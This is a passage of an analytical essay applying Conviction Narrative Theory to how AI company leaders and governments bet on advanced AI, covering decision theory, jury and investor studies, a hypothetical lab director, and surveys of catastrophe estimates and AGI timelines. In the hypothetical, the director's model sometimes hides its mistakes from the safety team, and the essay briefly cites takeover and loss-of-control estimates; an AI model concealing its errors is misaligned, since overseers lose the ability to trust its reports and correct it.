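# How shared narratives shape company and government bets on advanced AI under radical uncertainty

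## What does it mean to bet on a story rather than a probability?

Several of the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Their leaders have to decide how fast to go and how much to spend, and governments have to decide whether to help them, restrain them or leave them alone. None of these people can list everything that might follow from their decisions, and they disagree on the odds of the outcomes they can list. According to Conviction Narrative Theory (CNT), a psychological account of choice, people in this position settle on a story that feels right and act on the future it leads them to imagine. The more familiar account is that people weigh probabilities.

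### Choosing by the odds

Economists and philosophers usually describe a rational choice in terms of expected utility. The decision-maker gives each possible outcome of an action a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it would be. She multiplies the two numbers for each outcome, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar outside a house. He thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the police will catch him, and he gives the resulting prison, fines and disgrace a utility of −8. He thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he will get away, and he gives the loot, less some guilt, a utility of +3.

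(0.2 × −8) + (0.8 × 3) = −1.6 + 2.4 = +0.8

If staying at home is worth zero, he should break in. But a small change in his estimate of the chance of capture would reverse the answer. At 0.3, the total would be −0.3 and he should stay at home (the tipping point is 3/11, or about 0.27). Records of a thousand similar burglaries would let him defend one figure over the other, but without them his estimate is a guess, and the calculation doesn't make it more reliable.

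Decision-makers may lack a complete list of possible outcomes as well as the probabilities of each. Johnson and his co-authors also imagine the head of a toaster company who is thinking of making blenders. She assigns a probability of 0.4 to her engineers failing, 0.35 to the blender working but not selling, and 0.25 to it succeeding. These add up to one, but she has left out the possibilities that a competitor enters the market first or a regulator blocks the product, so the three probabilities should add up to less than one.

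People may also be unable to measure their options on a single scale of value. Suppose someone is choosing between life as a clarinettist and life as a lawyer, and finds neither clearly better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a 1% rise in the clarinettist's pay should settle the choice. For most people it would not, which suggests that they were not comparing amounts of the same thing.

Under radical uncertainty, people cannot list all the possible outcomes or cannot give them well-grounded probabilities. Decision theory uses the term "risk" for situations where they can do both. Johnson and colleagues think radical uncertainty usually comes with difficulty valuing the outcomes, which they call "fuzzy evaluation".

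### An old distinction, and the case against it

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer does not know which house will burn, but can estimate how many will in a large group. Knight argued that a business that knows its odds in this way can treat its losses as a fixed cost. A new venture is close to unique, so there is no group of similar cases to count, and the person behind it acts on opinion.

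John Maynard Keynes thought much the same. The economist John Kay recalls Keynes's examples from 1937 in *radical uncertainty*, a summary of his 2020 book with Mervyn King. Keynes considered the prospect of a European war and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete uncertain in his sense, but not roulette.

Economists later dropped Knight's distinction, largely because of an argument that began with the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In this argument, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person reveals by the bets she would take. If her degrees of belief are inconsistent, she is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Suppose she gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.6 as well. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't.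 She spends $1.20 and collects exactly one dollar. To avoid this, she needs her beliefs about everything she might have to bet on to obey the laws of probability. In the 1960s Milton Friedman wrote that he did not believe Knight's distinction was valid.

Kay says that sensible people refuse most bets. They say "I don't know", partly because anyone who offers odds on an obscure question probably knows more than they do. I doubt would-be regulators or company heads can do the same, though, because they cannot avoid betting.

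A government that does nothing about AI has still made a choice and will live with the result. Knight's own text also supports the case for using probabilities more than Kay acknowledges. Knight wrote that when only a single case is at issue, the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty doesn't affect how people act, because they express their opinions as probabilities anyway.

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. A more modest version of their reply gives up the single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of estimating the chance that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would struggle to explain why the answer isn't 0.75001. It may be more honest to hold a range, or a whole set of probability functions, like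 a committee whose members each have their own view. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further. In a passage in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he argued that a clear-headed person can decline to give a definite probability when the evidence does not warrant one.

Ranges can also explain choices that a single set of probabilities cannot. In one example, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but both are reasonable for someone who prefers known odds and thinks the chance of blue could be anywhere between zero and two thirds. Some experiments have found this pattern less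 common than its fame suggests.

The drawback is that a range of probabilities may not be enough to settle a decision. If the burglar puts his chance of capture somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, his expected utility runs from +1.9 down to −1.4. Some probabilities in that range favor the burglary and others don't, so he needs some further rule, or something else entirely, to decide.

According to conviction narrative theory (CNT), people rely on stories when they can't assign probabilities. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, the philosopher Daniel Greco (2023) objects that Johnson and colleagues, who proposed the theory, hold probability to a stricter standard than stories. He uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between "small-world" problems, which have a short list of options and outcomes, and "grand-world" problems, which include every option and every coherent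 hypothesis. Nobody has ever written down a grand-world problem. Greco argues that Johnson and colleagues fault probability for failing in the grand world but let their own decision-maker start with only a few stories. Whatever shortcuts narrow the endless possible stories to a few could also narrow the endless possible hypotheses, he argues, and she could then assign probabilities to those that remain.

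Greco seems right about this. Radical uncertainty makes probabilities hard to defend, but it does not show that people stop using them, and a person who cannot list every outcome cannot list every story either. The case for CNT has to rest on evidence about how people decide. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett stood by the theory in their reply to critics, *Narratives, probabilities, and the currency of thought* (2023). They noted that the commentators agreed that narratives are important but had little consensus about what radical uncertainty is.

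### A bet on a story

A fund manager's account of one investment illustrates the theory. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, take it from interviews with 52 asset managers. The manager, Tristan Cooper, was looking at a construction company worth about two billion euros. Its shares had fallen after a subsidiary admitted to accounting irregularities, and he had to decide whether the trouble was over. He analysed a lot of data, then went to see the chief financial officer to find out "what kind of guy he is". The officer had a decent explanation. Cooper reasoned that a company of that size could write off 60 million once without much harm, and he bought the shares.

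Six months later the company disclosed a second irregularity. Cooper thought that, mathematically, it did not matter. He held on for a while, saw people he knew selling, and sold with the shares down about 14%. The shares later recovered fully. He had bought on a story about an honest manager, a single mistake and a price that would recover, and he sold when he could no longer bear to hold on to that story. One interview, told in hindsight, cannot prove that the story drove his decisions, but it does show how such a bet would look to the person making it, and that the story can be correct.

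Johnson and colleagues define a narrative as a mental representation that combines four kinds of information: what causes what, in what order things happen, what the situation resembles, and what is good or bad about it. People use it to explain what they see, imagine what comes next, and keep acting. A shared narrative consists of the elements that members of a group hold in common and pass on. A conviction narrative has enough emotion attached to sustain a person through doubt, as Cooper's did for six months. Kay and King's related idea, the "reference narrative", is a realistic account of how a plan should go. They define risk as anything that might make the plan depart from that account, and a good plan as one that can withstand many such disruptions.

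### Why advanced AI is a candidate

Nobody has built AGI before, so there are no past cases to count. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that this limits the use of historical analogies, and that experts have no record of past AGI predictions to check their confidence against.

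People also disagree about what they are predicting. RAND researchers list eight definitions. Some concern economically valuable work, others the ability to automate AI research, and one requires a change to society as large as the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts vary widely with the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But clearer definitions would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

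What a company achieves by slowing down also depends on what its rivals do, and they are weighing the same choice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the statement, each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert thinks agreement could be harder to reach than it was for the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

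Not everything about AI is radically uncertain. The RAND paper finds predictive value in trends in computing power and in the regular way that models have improved with scale. Someone planning a data centre can estimate a good deal from these. The paper also counts capital investment as a signal, since investors are making informed bets with their own money. That inference is weaker if the investors are all acting on the same story, because even a trillion dollars of investment may then reflect only one shared opinion.

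### The bets and the stories

A bet here means a commitment that is hard to undo and is made before the outcome is clear. Founding an AI company is a bet, and so is funding data centres. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four of the biggest US technology companies plan to spend roughly $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. A government that restricts chip exports is betting that its rival will fall behind rather than learn to make the chips itself. One that declines to regulate AI is betting that any harm will arrive slowly enough to fix afterwards.

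Slowing down is also a bet that the extra time will be worth more than the lost ground. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Three days later, Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

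Five stories compete to make sense of these choices:

- The United States and China are in a race to AGI or superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), and the winner will gain lasting dominance. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*.
- Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so developers who care about safety must be at the front.
- AI that automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* describe this as a real risk.
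- AI is a normal technology, and its effects will spread at the speed of human institutions. Factory electrification is the favourite precedent: productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after adoption began.
- The spending is a financial bubble. In Kiplinger's *The Risks of an AI Bubble*, John Miley takes this view and adds that a bubble is not entirely a bad thing; Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, describes a Wall Street divided over whether the latest warnings are real.

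A person can believe more than one of these stories at once, and the same fact can support several. To someone who believes in the race, $720 billion is the price of staying ahead. Someone who fears losing control thinks the spending brings the danger closer, and someone who sees a bubble thinks revenue may never repay it. People also interpret a proposal to slow down according to the story they believe. The American companies presented theirs as a safety measure, while China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

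How much the stories matter depends on whether company leaders and officials act on them, or decide on other grounds and tell the story afterwards. It also depends on how a story spreads from a few people to an industry or a government, and why it persists despite evidence against it. Finally, it depends on whether decisions improve with the proposed remedies, such as writing out several different futures, playing through a crisis in a wargame, or assigning people to attack a plan's assumptions.

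## How is a story supposed to produce a decision?

To make a decision, people need to predict what will happen if they act and combine that prediction with what they want. In expected utility theory, they do this by assigning probabilities to outcomes and multiplying them by utilities. Johnson and colleagues propose that under radical uncertainty, people instead use a narrative to predict what will happen and emotion to combine that prediction with what they want.

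They set out CNT as twelve propositions, two about narratives themselves and ten about what people do with them.

| Part of the theory | Propositions |
|---|---|
| Narratives | People hold structured accounts of a situation that tie together simpler pieces of knowledge. They rely on these accounts in real decisions under radical uncertainty. |
| Explanation | People judge rival narratives by rules of thumb. They experience a good fit as a feeling. |
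| Simulation | People imagine a future by running a narrative forward. They imagine one future at a time. |
| Affective evaluation | Feelings about imagined futures move people to choose. People judge those futures on standard dimensions, such as pleasantness, or against a goal they have at that moment. Emotions help them manage decisions that last a long time. |
| Communication | Shared narratives help groups to coordinate. They shape what people learn from one another, and they evolve. They spread through social networks. |

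### One director, start to finish

Elena, a hypothetical director at an AI company, has to decide whether to start training a much larger model in January or spend six months testing the current one first. The training run will tie up most of the company's computers for a year. She knows that a rival has signed an enormous contract for computing power and that its engineers have stopped speaking at conferences. Her company's current model has become much better at programming, but her safety team has found that it sometimes hides its mistakes, and they don't know why.

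Two stories fit what Elena knows about the rival. It may be close to releasing something powerful, or it may have run out of ideas and be buying computers, hoping that size will help. She has no record of similar cases to count, so she falls back on rules of thumb. People tend to favour explanations that are simple, that cover more of the facts, and that resemble something familiar. The story of an imminent release explains the contract and the silence, and it reminds her of a phone maker she once worked for, which delayed a product by a year and never recovered. That story just feels right to her, and she does not notice herself comparing the two on simplicity or coverage.

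From here on, she uses that story to work out where each option leads. When she imagines starting in January, she pictures a launch the following winter, loyal customers, and enough revenue to pay for research into why the model hides its mistakes. When she imagines waiting, she pictures the rival launching in spring and her customers and best engineers leaving. She pictures one future for each option, rather than ten that she then averages.

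The January future excites her and the other one fills her with dread, so she chooses January. Feelings are useful here because she has no common scale for money, safety and reputation. According to CNT, she can judge an imagined future as she would a real event, by how pleasant, certain and controllable it seems. She can also judge it by whichever goal is on her mind. If she has just left a meeting about keeping the company independent, she will ask whether it is still independent in each future. She might have asked something else after a meeting about the safety team's findings.

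Elena then has to persuade the board. She can't tell them everything she is thinking, so she passes on fragments: the claim that whoever waits will lose, the comparison with the phone maker, and a sense of urgency. The board members fit these into their own stories, and one of them repeats the claim about waiting to an investor. Elena's reputation now depends on the story too. She also has to keep going for a year as new facts come in, and the outcome will change the story that she and everyone who heard it use next time.

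### What jurors do with evidence

Some of the evidence that people choose between stories in this way comes from research on juries. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that a juror turns the evidence into a story about what happened, learns the possible verdicts from the judge, and picks the verdict that best matches the story. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), they had people drawn from jury pools decide a case individually. The participants overwhelmingly defended their verdicts with causal stories about what the people in the case had intended and done, and those who reached different verdicts told different stories.

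That result leaves open whether the story came before the verdict, since anyone asked to defend a decision will probably tell a story about it. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes a later experiment that tested this better, because the researchers changed how easy each story was to build. Mock jurors all heard the same evidence, but each side's evidence was presented either in the order the events had happened or in the order witnesses had given it at the original trial, which jumped about in time. Jurors were most likely to convict when only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, and least likely when only the defence's did.

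In an unpublished study by Hastie, 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement set out the prosecution's story in advance, compared with 40% when it set out the defence's. Hastie also suspected that a weak alternative story may be worse than none. Between 48% and 54% of mock jurors convicted after hearing a weak defence story, compared with 42% to 45% of those who heard none. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, though other researchers have since published a similar finding.

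In *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), twenty college students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, three worked through the legal requirements, and the other two fitted none of the expected patterns. Only one student fully considered every requirement in the judge's instructions. The students filled gaps in the evidence with motives, most often corporate greed among those who found against the company.

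In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington say that a juror's confidence in a story depends on how much of the evidence it covers, whether it is complete and consistent, whether it resembles other stories the juror knows, and whether there is a serious competing story. They warn that jurors swayed by these qualities give too little weight to how reliable each source is. If Elena is like these jurors, she could give gossip about the rival's engineers as much weight as the signed contract because the gossip completes the story.

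There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the comparison with jurors. Hastie and Pennington found that a few jurors skipped parts of the process, and their research had not covered politically charged cases or cases likely to provoke prejudice or strong emotion. Decisions about AI are often both emotional and political. Elena also has to predict what will happen, and her career depends on the result, whereas a juror explains something that has already happened to other people and gains nothing from the verdict.

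### Predicting from a single explanation

In one set of experiments by Johnson and colleagues, participants read about companies whose share prices had recently changed and predicted what would happen next. They predicted bigger further changes when they had an explanation for the past change than when they had none. Standard financial theory holds that the reason for a past change should not matter, because the current price already reflects anything the public knows. Predictions were most extreme when the explanation concerned the company itself, such as a bad management decision, rather than something external, such as a market crash. Even participants who read that a price change was random expected the trend to continue to some extent.

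They also treated unexplained rises and unexplained falls differently. After an unexplained rise, their forecasts were close to those they made when the company's own qualities explained the rise. After an unexplained fall, they were closer to treating the change as random. Johnson and colleagues think this could contribute to a bubble, because good news builds on itself more readily than bad news.

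In another experiment, some participants read good or bad news about a company that had come out before the latest share price. With no news, they expected the price to rise by 4.3% over two weeks. With good news they expected a rise of 10.1%, and with bad news a fall of 5.9%. Real markets drift a little in the direction of the news and then return to trend, so participants who knew this should have expected the gap between the good-news and bad-news forecasts to narrow over a longer period. When they forecast a year ahead, it widened, to a rise of 16.1% against a fall of 5.9%. News about the next quarter's earnings also moved the forecasts more than news about the last quarter's. On CNT's account, participants had sorted the companies into good and bad and extended each story into the future.

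I don't think these forecasts prove much about stories on their own. Someone who thinks in probabilities but believes markets take a year to absorb news would make much the same predictions. Johnson and colleagues accept that no single study of this kind establishes that people use narratives, and they base their argument on the studies taken together.

A different experiment is harder to explain away. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 75% chance that the central bank will raise interest rates and a 25% chance that it will leave them alone. She expects share prices to fall by 8% in the first case and to rise by 4% in the second. (These percentage changes are invented.) If she uses both possibilities, her forecast is a weighted average:

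(0.75 × −8) + (0.25 × 4) = −6 + 1 = −5

If an investor treats the likelier story as certain, she will forecast −8% instead of the weighted average of −5%. We can tell which she is doing by changing the effect of the less likely policy. If that policy would raise prices by 12% rather than 4%, the weighted average moves to −3%, but an investor who has rounded 75% up to 100% will still forecast −8%.

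Johnson and colleagues report that investors rounded probabilities when making forecasts. Their forecasts changed a great deal when the experimenters changed the effect of the likelier policy, but did not differ when the experimenters changed the effect of the less likely one. This happened even in a version that showed participants the probabilities. The researchers call this "digitization" because people turn a degree of belief into a one or a zero.

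In their reply to critics, Johnson and colleagues add that participants were less confident in their forecasts when the two stories pointed to different futures, even though their forecasts ignored the less likely one.

People do reason with more than one possibility when one of them involves danger or a moral violation, and expertise in a subject may make them more likely to. These exceptions could matter as much as the rule for decisions about advanced AI, because the less likely story is often the dangerous one and many of the people deciding are experts. It is also awkward for CNT that its strongest result includes a task with known probabilities, because the theory is meant for situations without them. The experiment shows that people will disregard a probability they are given, but it doesn't show how they behave when no one can give them one.

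### Conviction and doubt

After making a decision, people have to keep going until they learn how it turned out. Tuckett studied how they do this by interviewing fund managers in 2007 and 2011. Independent coders sorted 165 accounts of purchases from the 2007 interviews by theme. In 45% of the accounts, the manager described spotting something attractive through unusual skill or effort, and in 39%, the company or its industry offered an exceptional opportunity. Limits on how badly things could go came up in 27%, trustworthy management in 26%, and managers keeping their own emotions under control in 11%.

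The interviews contain two kinds of story that seem to serve different purposes. "Attractor" stories create excitement about an exceptional gain, and 90% of the managers told at least one. In "doubt-repelling" stories, which 88% told, managers raised a worry and then answered it, for example by pointing to a competent chief executive. Tuckett and Nikolic note that some managers hired private investigators to settle their doubts. One manager, responsible for a $35 billion portfolio, had bought shares in a company that was having trouble with its main supplier. His team had looked into the problem and concluded that it was less serious than reported. The shares rose by more than 50% within weeks. He argued that investors who wait until everything is clear miss most of the profit.

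People who are asked to describe their decisions will tell stories, no matter how they actually decided. Johnson and colleagues concede that the interviews are not conclusive about how the managers thought. The high percentages are also a weakness, because if almost everyone tells both sorts of story about what they bought, we cannot use the stories to distinguish good purchases from bad ones. We would also need to hear about the investments the managers turned down to know whether those lacked such a story.

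In one laboratory study, investors whose situation had triggered excitement or attraction judged the favourable arguments more relevant, and those whose situation had triggered anxiety judged the unfavourable ones more relevant. These judgments in turn influenced what they chose, so emotion acted through their reasoning rather than replacing it.

Tuckett distinguishes two states of mind in which a person can hold a conviction. In an integrated state, she acts on her story while accepting that it may be wrong, and she is curious about unwelcome news. In a divided state, she feels no conflict because she pays no attention to anything that would cause it. News that fits her story strengthens her conviction, and she does not take in other news. Tuckett and Nikolic think the information she blocks out remains in the background, where it can still surface but she cannot reflect on it. They also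 think everyone has both dispositions at once, with one dominant at any moment.

Suppose that in March, two months into the training run, Elena's safety team reports that the current model is hiding its mistakes more often. In a divided state, she calls this teething trouble and doesn't open the appendix, dismissing the report without really considering it. In an integrated state, the report worries her. She may keep the training going, but she asks the team what they would need to see before recommending a halt, and she reconsiders the idea that her rival has simply stalled.

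The two Elenas may do exactly the same thing for some time, so the distinction is hard to apply from outside. A failed bet doesn't prove that the person who made it was in a divided state, and neither does sticking with a story. Tristan Cooper's first judgment about his construction shares was right, but he gave in to his doubts and sold them.

Tuckett and Nikolic suggest two signs that researchers could look for in advance. When a divided state takes hold across a group, the range of topics people write about should shrink, and anxious words should become steadily rarer relative to excited ones. Studies of large collections of text found both signs before the 2008 financial crisis. In news articles about Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the tone grew increasingly exuberant from 2005 to mid-2007 and stopped tracking house prices. But the researchers already knew when the crisis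 had happened, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such crises are too rare for any method to settle what caused them. A stronger test would be to publish the measure first and then see whether trouble follows.

### Is acting on a story a mistake?

Johnson and colleagues think that people often decide reasonably well by acting on narratives, so CNT is not a theory of human error. They regard conviction as neither good nor bad in itself. Someone who waits for proof may never act, and someone with no attachment to a plan may abandon it at each setback, like the novice investors who trade so often that fees reduce their gains.

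They give two reasons why stories might be good guides even when nobody can calculate the odds. People can revise a story after seeing how their own actions turned out. They also inherit stories from others, and a story that has led many people to act successfully is more likely to survive than one that has ruined them. Elena's memory of the phone maker is a small example of an inherited story.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a story can spread for reasons that have little to do with whether it helps anyone decide well. It may be catchy, or repeating it may show which group a person belongs to. Johnson and colleagues raise this problem themselves in their reply, although none of their critics had, and leave it for future research.

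For someone in Elena's position, both kinds of correction look slow. She may make a decision of this size two or three times in her career, and if the launch goes well, she will not know whether her story was true or she was lucky. No story about how to build AGI safely has yet passed a test. But she has to act on something, so relying on a story is not in itself a mistake. It would be stronger evidence of a mistake if she had stopped listening to her safety team.

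How precise Elena's story is also matters. In experiments that Johnson and colleagues describe, people were more confident in an investment with a predicted return of exactly 8% than in one with a range of 3% to 13%. But they trusted the forecaster less once exact forecasts had proved unreliable. If Elena promises the board a launch in a particular month, she may win their support more easily, but she may also lose it faster if she misses the date.

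### What the critics said

The original article appeared with 27 commentaries, and several of them questioned whether CNT explains how narratives lead to decisions.

Newell and Szollosi asked whether CNT is a theory of everything or of nothing. If people turn to narratives only when probabilities are unavailable, they must be able to recognize when that is the case, and the theory doesn't explain how they do. If they use narratives all the time, the theory risks becoming a set of general remarks about thinking and feeling. Either way, it doesn't explain how people build a narrative.

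Johnson and colleagues answered that other researchers had already studied causal reasoning, analogy and emotion, but CNT was new in how it fits them together. They said people take many narratives ready-made from family, history and society, and assemble others from causes and analogies they remember. They accepted that if people have a separate mechanism for handling known risks, CNT would need a way to identify when people use narratives. They said they aimed to explain decisions, not predict them, because what a person decides depends on too many particulars.

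I think that last concession grants much of the objection, because if CNT does not predict what Elena will choose, nothing she chooses can be evidence against it. Some parts of CNT are still testable. For example, the experiment on interest rates could have contradicted the claim that people forecast from one story at a time, but it did not.

Another commentator pointed out that people facing the unknown often explore. An infant will put an unfamiliar object in its mouth, and adults too can prod a situation to see what happens before they have any story about it. Johnson and colleagues did not address this point directly. They grouped the commentary with others that try to absorb CNT into a general theory of the brain as a machine for reducing uncertainty, and objected that such theories rely on probabilities people do not have. Their original article has a better answer: a long decision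 can be run as a series of experiments, with each action providing information about the story behind it. I would add that exploring works best when mistakes have minor consequences. Elena can try a new test on her current model in an afternoon, but she can't experiment that way with a year-long training run.

Andreetta, Spalla and Treves argued that a narrative can influence a choice without any emotional evaluation and without explaining the situation. Their evidence comes from studies of incidental learning, in which people pick up patterns without trying to. The fragments they pick up are too incomplete to support predictions and carry no sense of good or bad, but still bias what people choose. Johnson and colleagues replied that they did not know whether emotion plays a part in such decisions, like picking the right answer in a memory test, and that CNT is not meant to explain them.

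The reply is fair for memory tests. But if a fragment can influence people without their feeling anything about it, some of the influence of stories on big decisions may bypass CNT's sequence. A board member who has heard "whoever waits will lose" twenty times might lean towards January without having imagined any future.

Breithaupt, Hicks, Hiskes and Lagrange questioned the claim about single futures, arguing that people keep several possibilities open throughout a decision and are better off for it. In response, Johnson and colleagues narrowed their claim. They said that people can consider several futures in turn and compare them, but then provisionally adopt one. In their view, people typically cannot hold all the futures in mind together and weight each by its probability. The narrower claim is more plausible and leaves room for hedging. It also means that a second scenario in a company's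 planning documents would not refute the theory.

Nick Chater suspected that people mostly make up narratives afterwards to justify what they have done. Johnson and colleagues agreed that people do this, but pointed to the experiments in which changing one element of a story changed the decision. Grossmann, Meyers and Eibach asked, in *The wisdom in the story* (2023), whether radical uncertainty might itself be a narrative. Elena's belief that nobody can estimate the odds, for example, may be a story she has accepted because it feels right, and it would excuse her from trying.

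### Where a theory of biased probabilities would differ

Behavioural economists have long known that people are poor at probability. They usually assume that people weigh outcomes by their chances but distort the weights, for instance by treating a 30% chance as if it were 20%. Such a theory can explain a lot of odd behaviour without stories, so CNT needs to predict something different.

Suppose Elena thinks there is a 70% chance that her rival is about to release a powerful model and a 30% chance that the rival has stalled. If the release is imminent, waiting six months loses her 10 points on some scale. If the rival has stalled, waiting gains her 20 points, because she can test her model properly with no downside. She will wait if the sum of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is above zero.

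- With accurate weights, waiting is worth (0.7 × −10) + (0.3 × 20) = −1.
- If she shrinks the 30% to 20%, it is worth (0.8 × −10) + (0.2 × 20) = −4.
- If she adopts the likelier story as true, it is worth −10.

In all three cases she starts in January. Suppose the safety team then persuades her that proper testing would be worth 60 points instead of 20. The value of waiting rises to +11 with accurate weights and +4 with distorted weights, so in both cases she waits. If she has adopted the story of the imminent release, the value stays at −10, because the 60 points belong to a future she is not considering, and no argument about the benefits of testing in that future will change her decision. She will change her mind only if she abandons the story, and then abruptly, because the value of waiting will jump from −10 to +60.

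The experiment on interest rates found the pattern in the third case. Johnson and colleagues call it "flatly inconsistent" with probabilistic theories, though they allow that someone may yet reconcile the two. The jury experiments are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If jurors only add up the weight of the evidence, rearranging it should not change their verdict, but biased probabilities could also explain the change if jurors give too little weight to evidence presented in a muddled order.

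Greco's objection that defenders of probability can use rules of thumb too also applies here. Johnson and colleagues agree in principle, but reply that in practice probabilistic theorists treat rules of thumb as approximations to a correct calculation. Johnson and colleagues think no such calculation exists under radical uncertainty. People can also judge one thing likelier than another without numbers. Someone who glances at two bags of marbles can see which contains more black marbles, and bet accordingly, with little idea how many there are in either.

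All of this evidence comes from mock juries, laboratory experiments and finance, and none from people deciding what to do about AI. The fund managers are the nearest match, since they commit large sums on incomplete information and have to defend their choices to others. But a fund manager makes many bets and can check the price of each one every day. Elena has one training run, and in March she will have no market price to help her judge whether she was right to start it.

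## Do AI leaders and officials decide by probabilities?

Several AI leaders have publicly estimated the chance of disaster. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". If people in his position decide by probabilities, estimates like this should appear in the rules their companies follow.

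### The chance of catastrophe

People in the field call this kind of figure p(doom). The term doesn't specify what counts as doom, what period the figure covers, or whether it assumes that someone builds AGI.

| Who | Answer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | 25% | Things going very badly |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (2025) | Above zero | No figure, but big enough to take seriously |
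| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (2024) | Above zero | No figure, but worth careful research |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | More than 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute (2026) | 50% | Doom, if anyone creates superintelligence |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta (2024) | Under 0.01% | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |

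Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated about a 20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives two answers to the same question, more than 50% on his own judgement and 10% to 20% once he allows for what other people think.

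In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced the 2047 date for machines outperforming humans also estimated the probability of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 14.4%. Two speakers could therefore honestly cite the same survey and give figures that differ by nearly a factor of three.

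### When AGI might arrive

Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is framed. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings, with the same definition, can move the answer by ten to 15 years. That is about as large as the change they note between two surveys held a year apart, in which the median moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives more recent dates. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. The median expert gave this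 an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The words "assuming it happens" are easy to lose. Putting them back, and treating the median answers as if they came from one person, gives:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

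This imaginary expert's probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% some time after 2050. The question was also oddly framed, since it asked whether more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from the panel after readers found an error involving this sort of framing.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run the panel, found that roughly half the spread in its forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

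The panel's forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. By early September 2026, AI had helped to solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move. A government that planned around the panel's medians would have had less time than it expected, though neither case shows that a forecast was wrong, because an event with a 60% chance of happening by 2040 can happen in 2026.

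### Same present, different future

Company staff and the public differ even more than experts do among themselves. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

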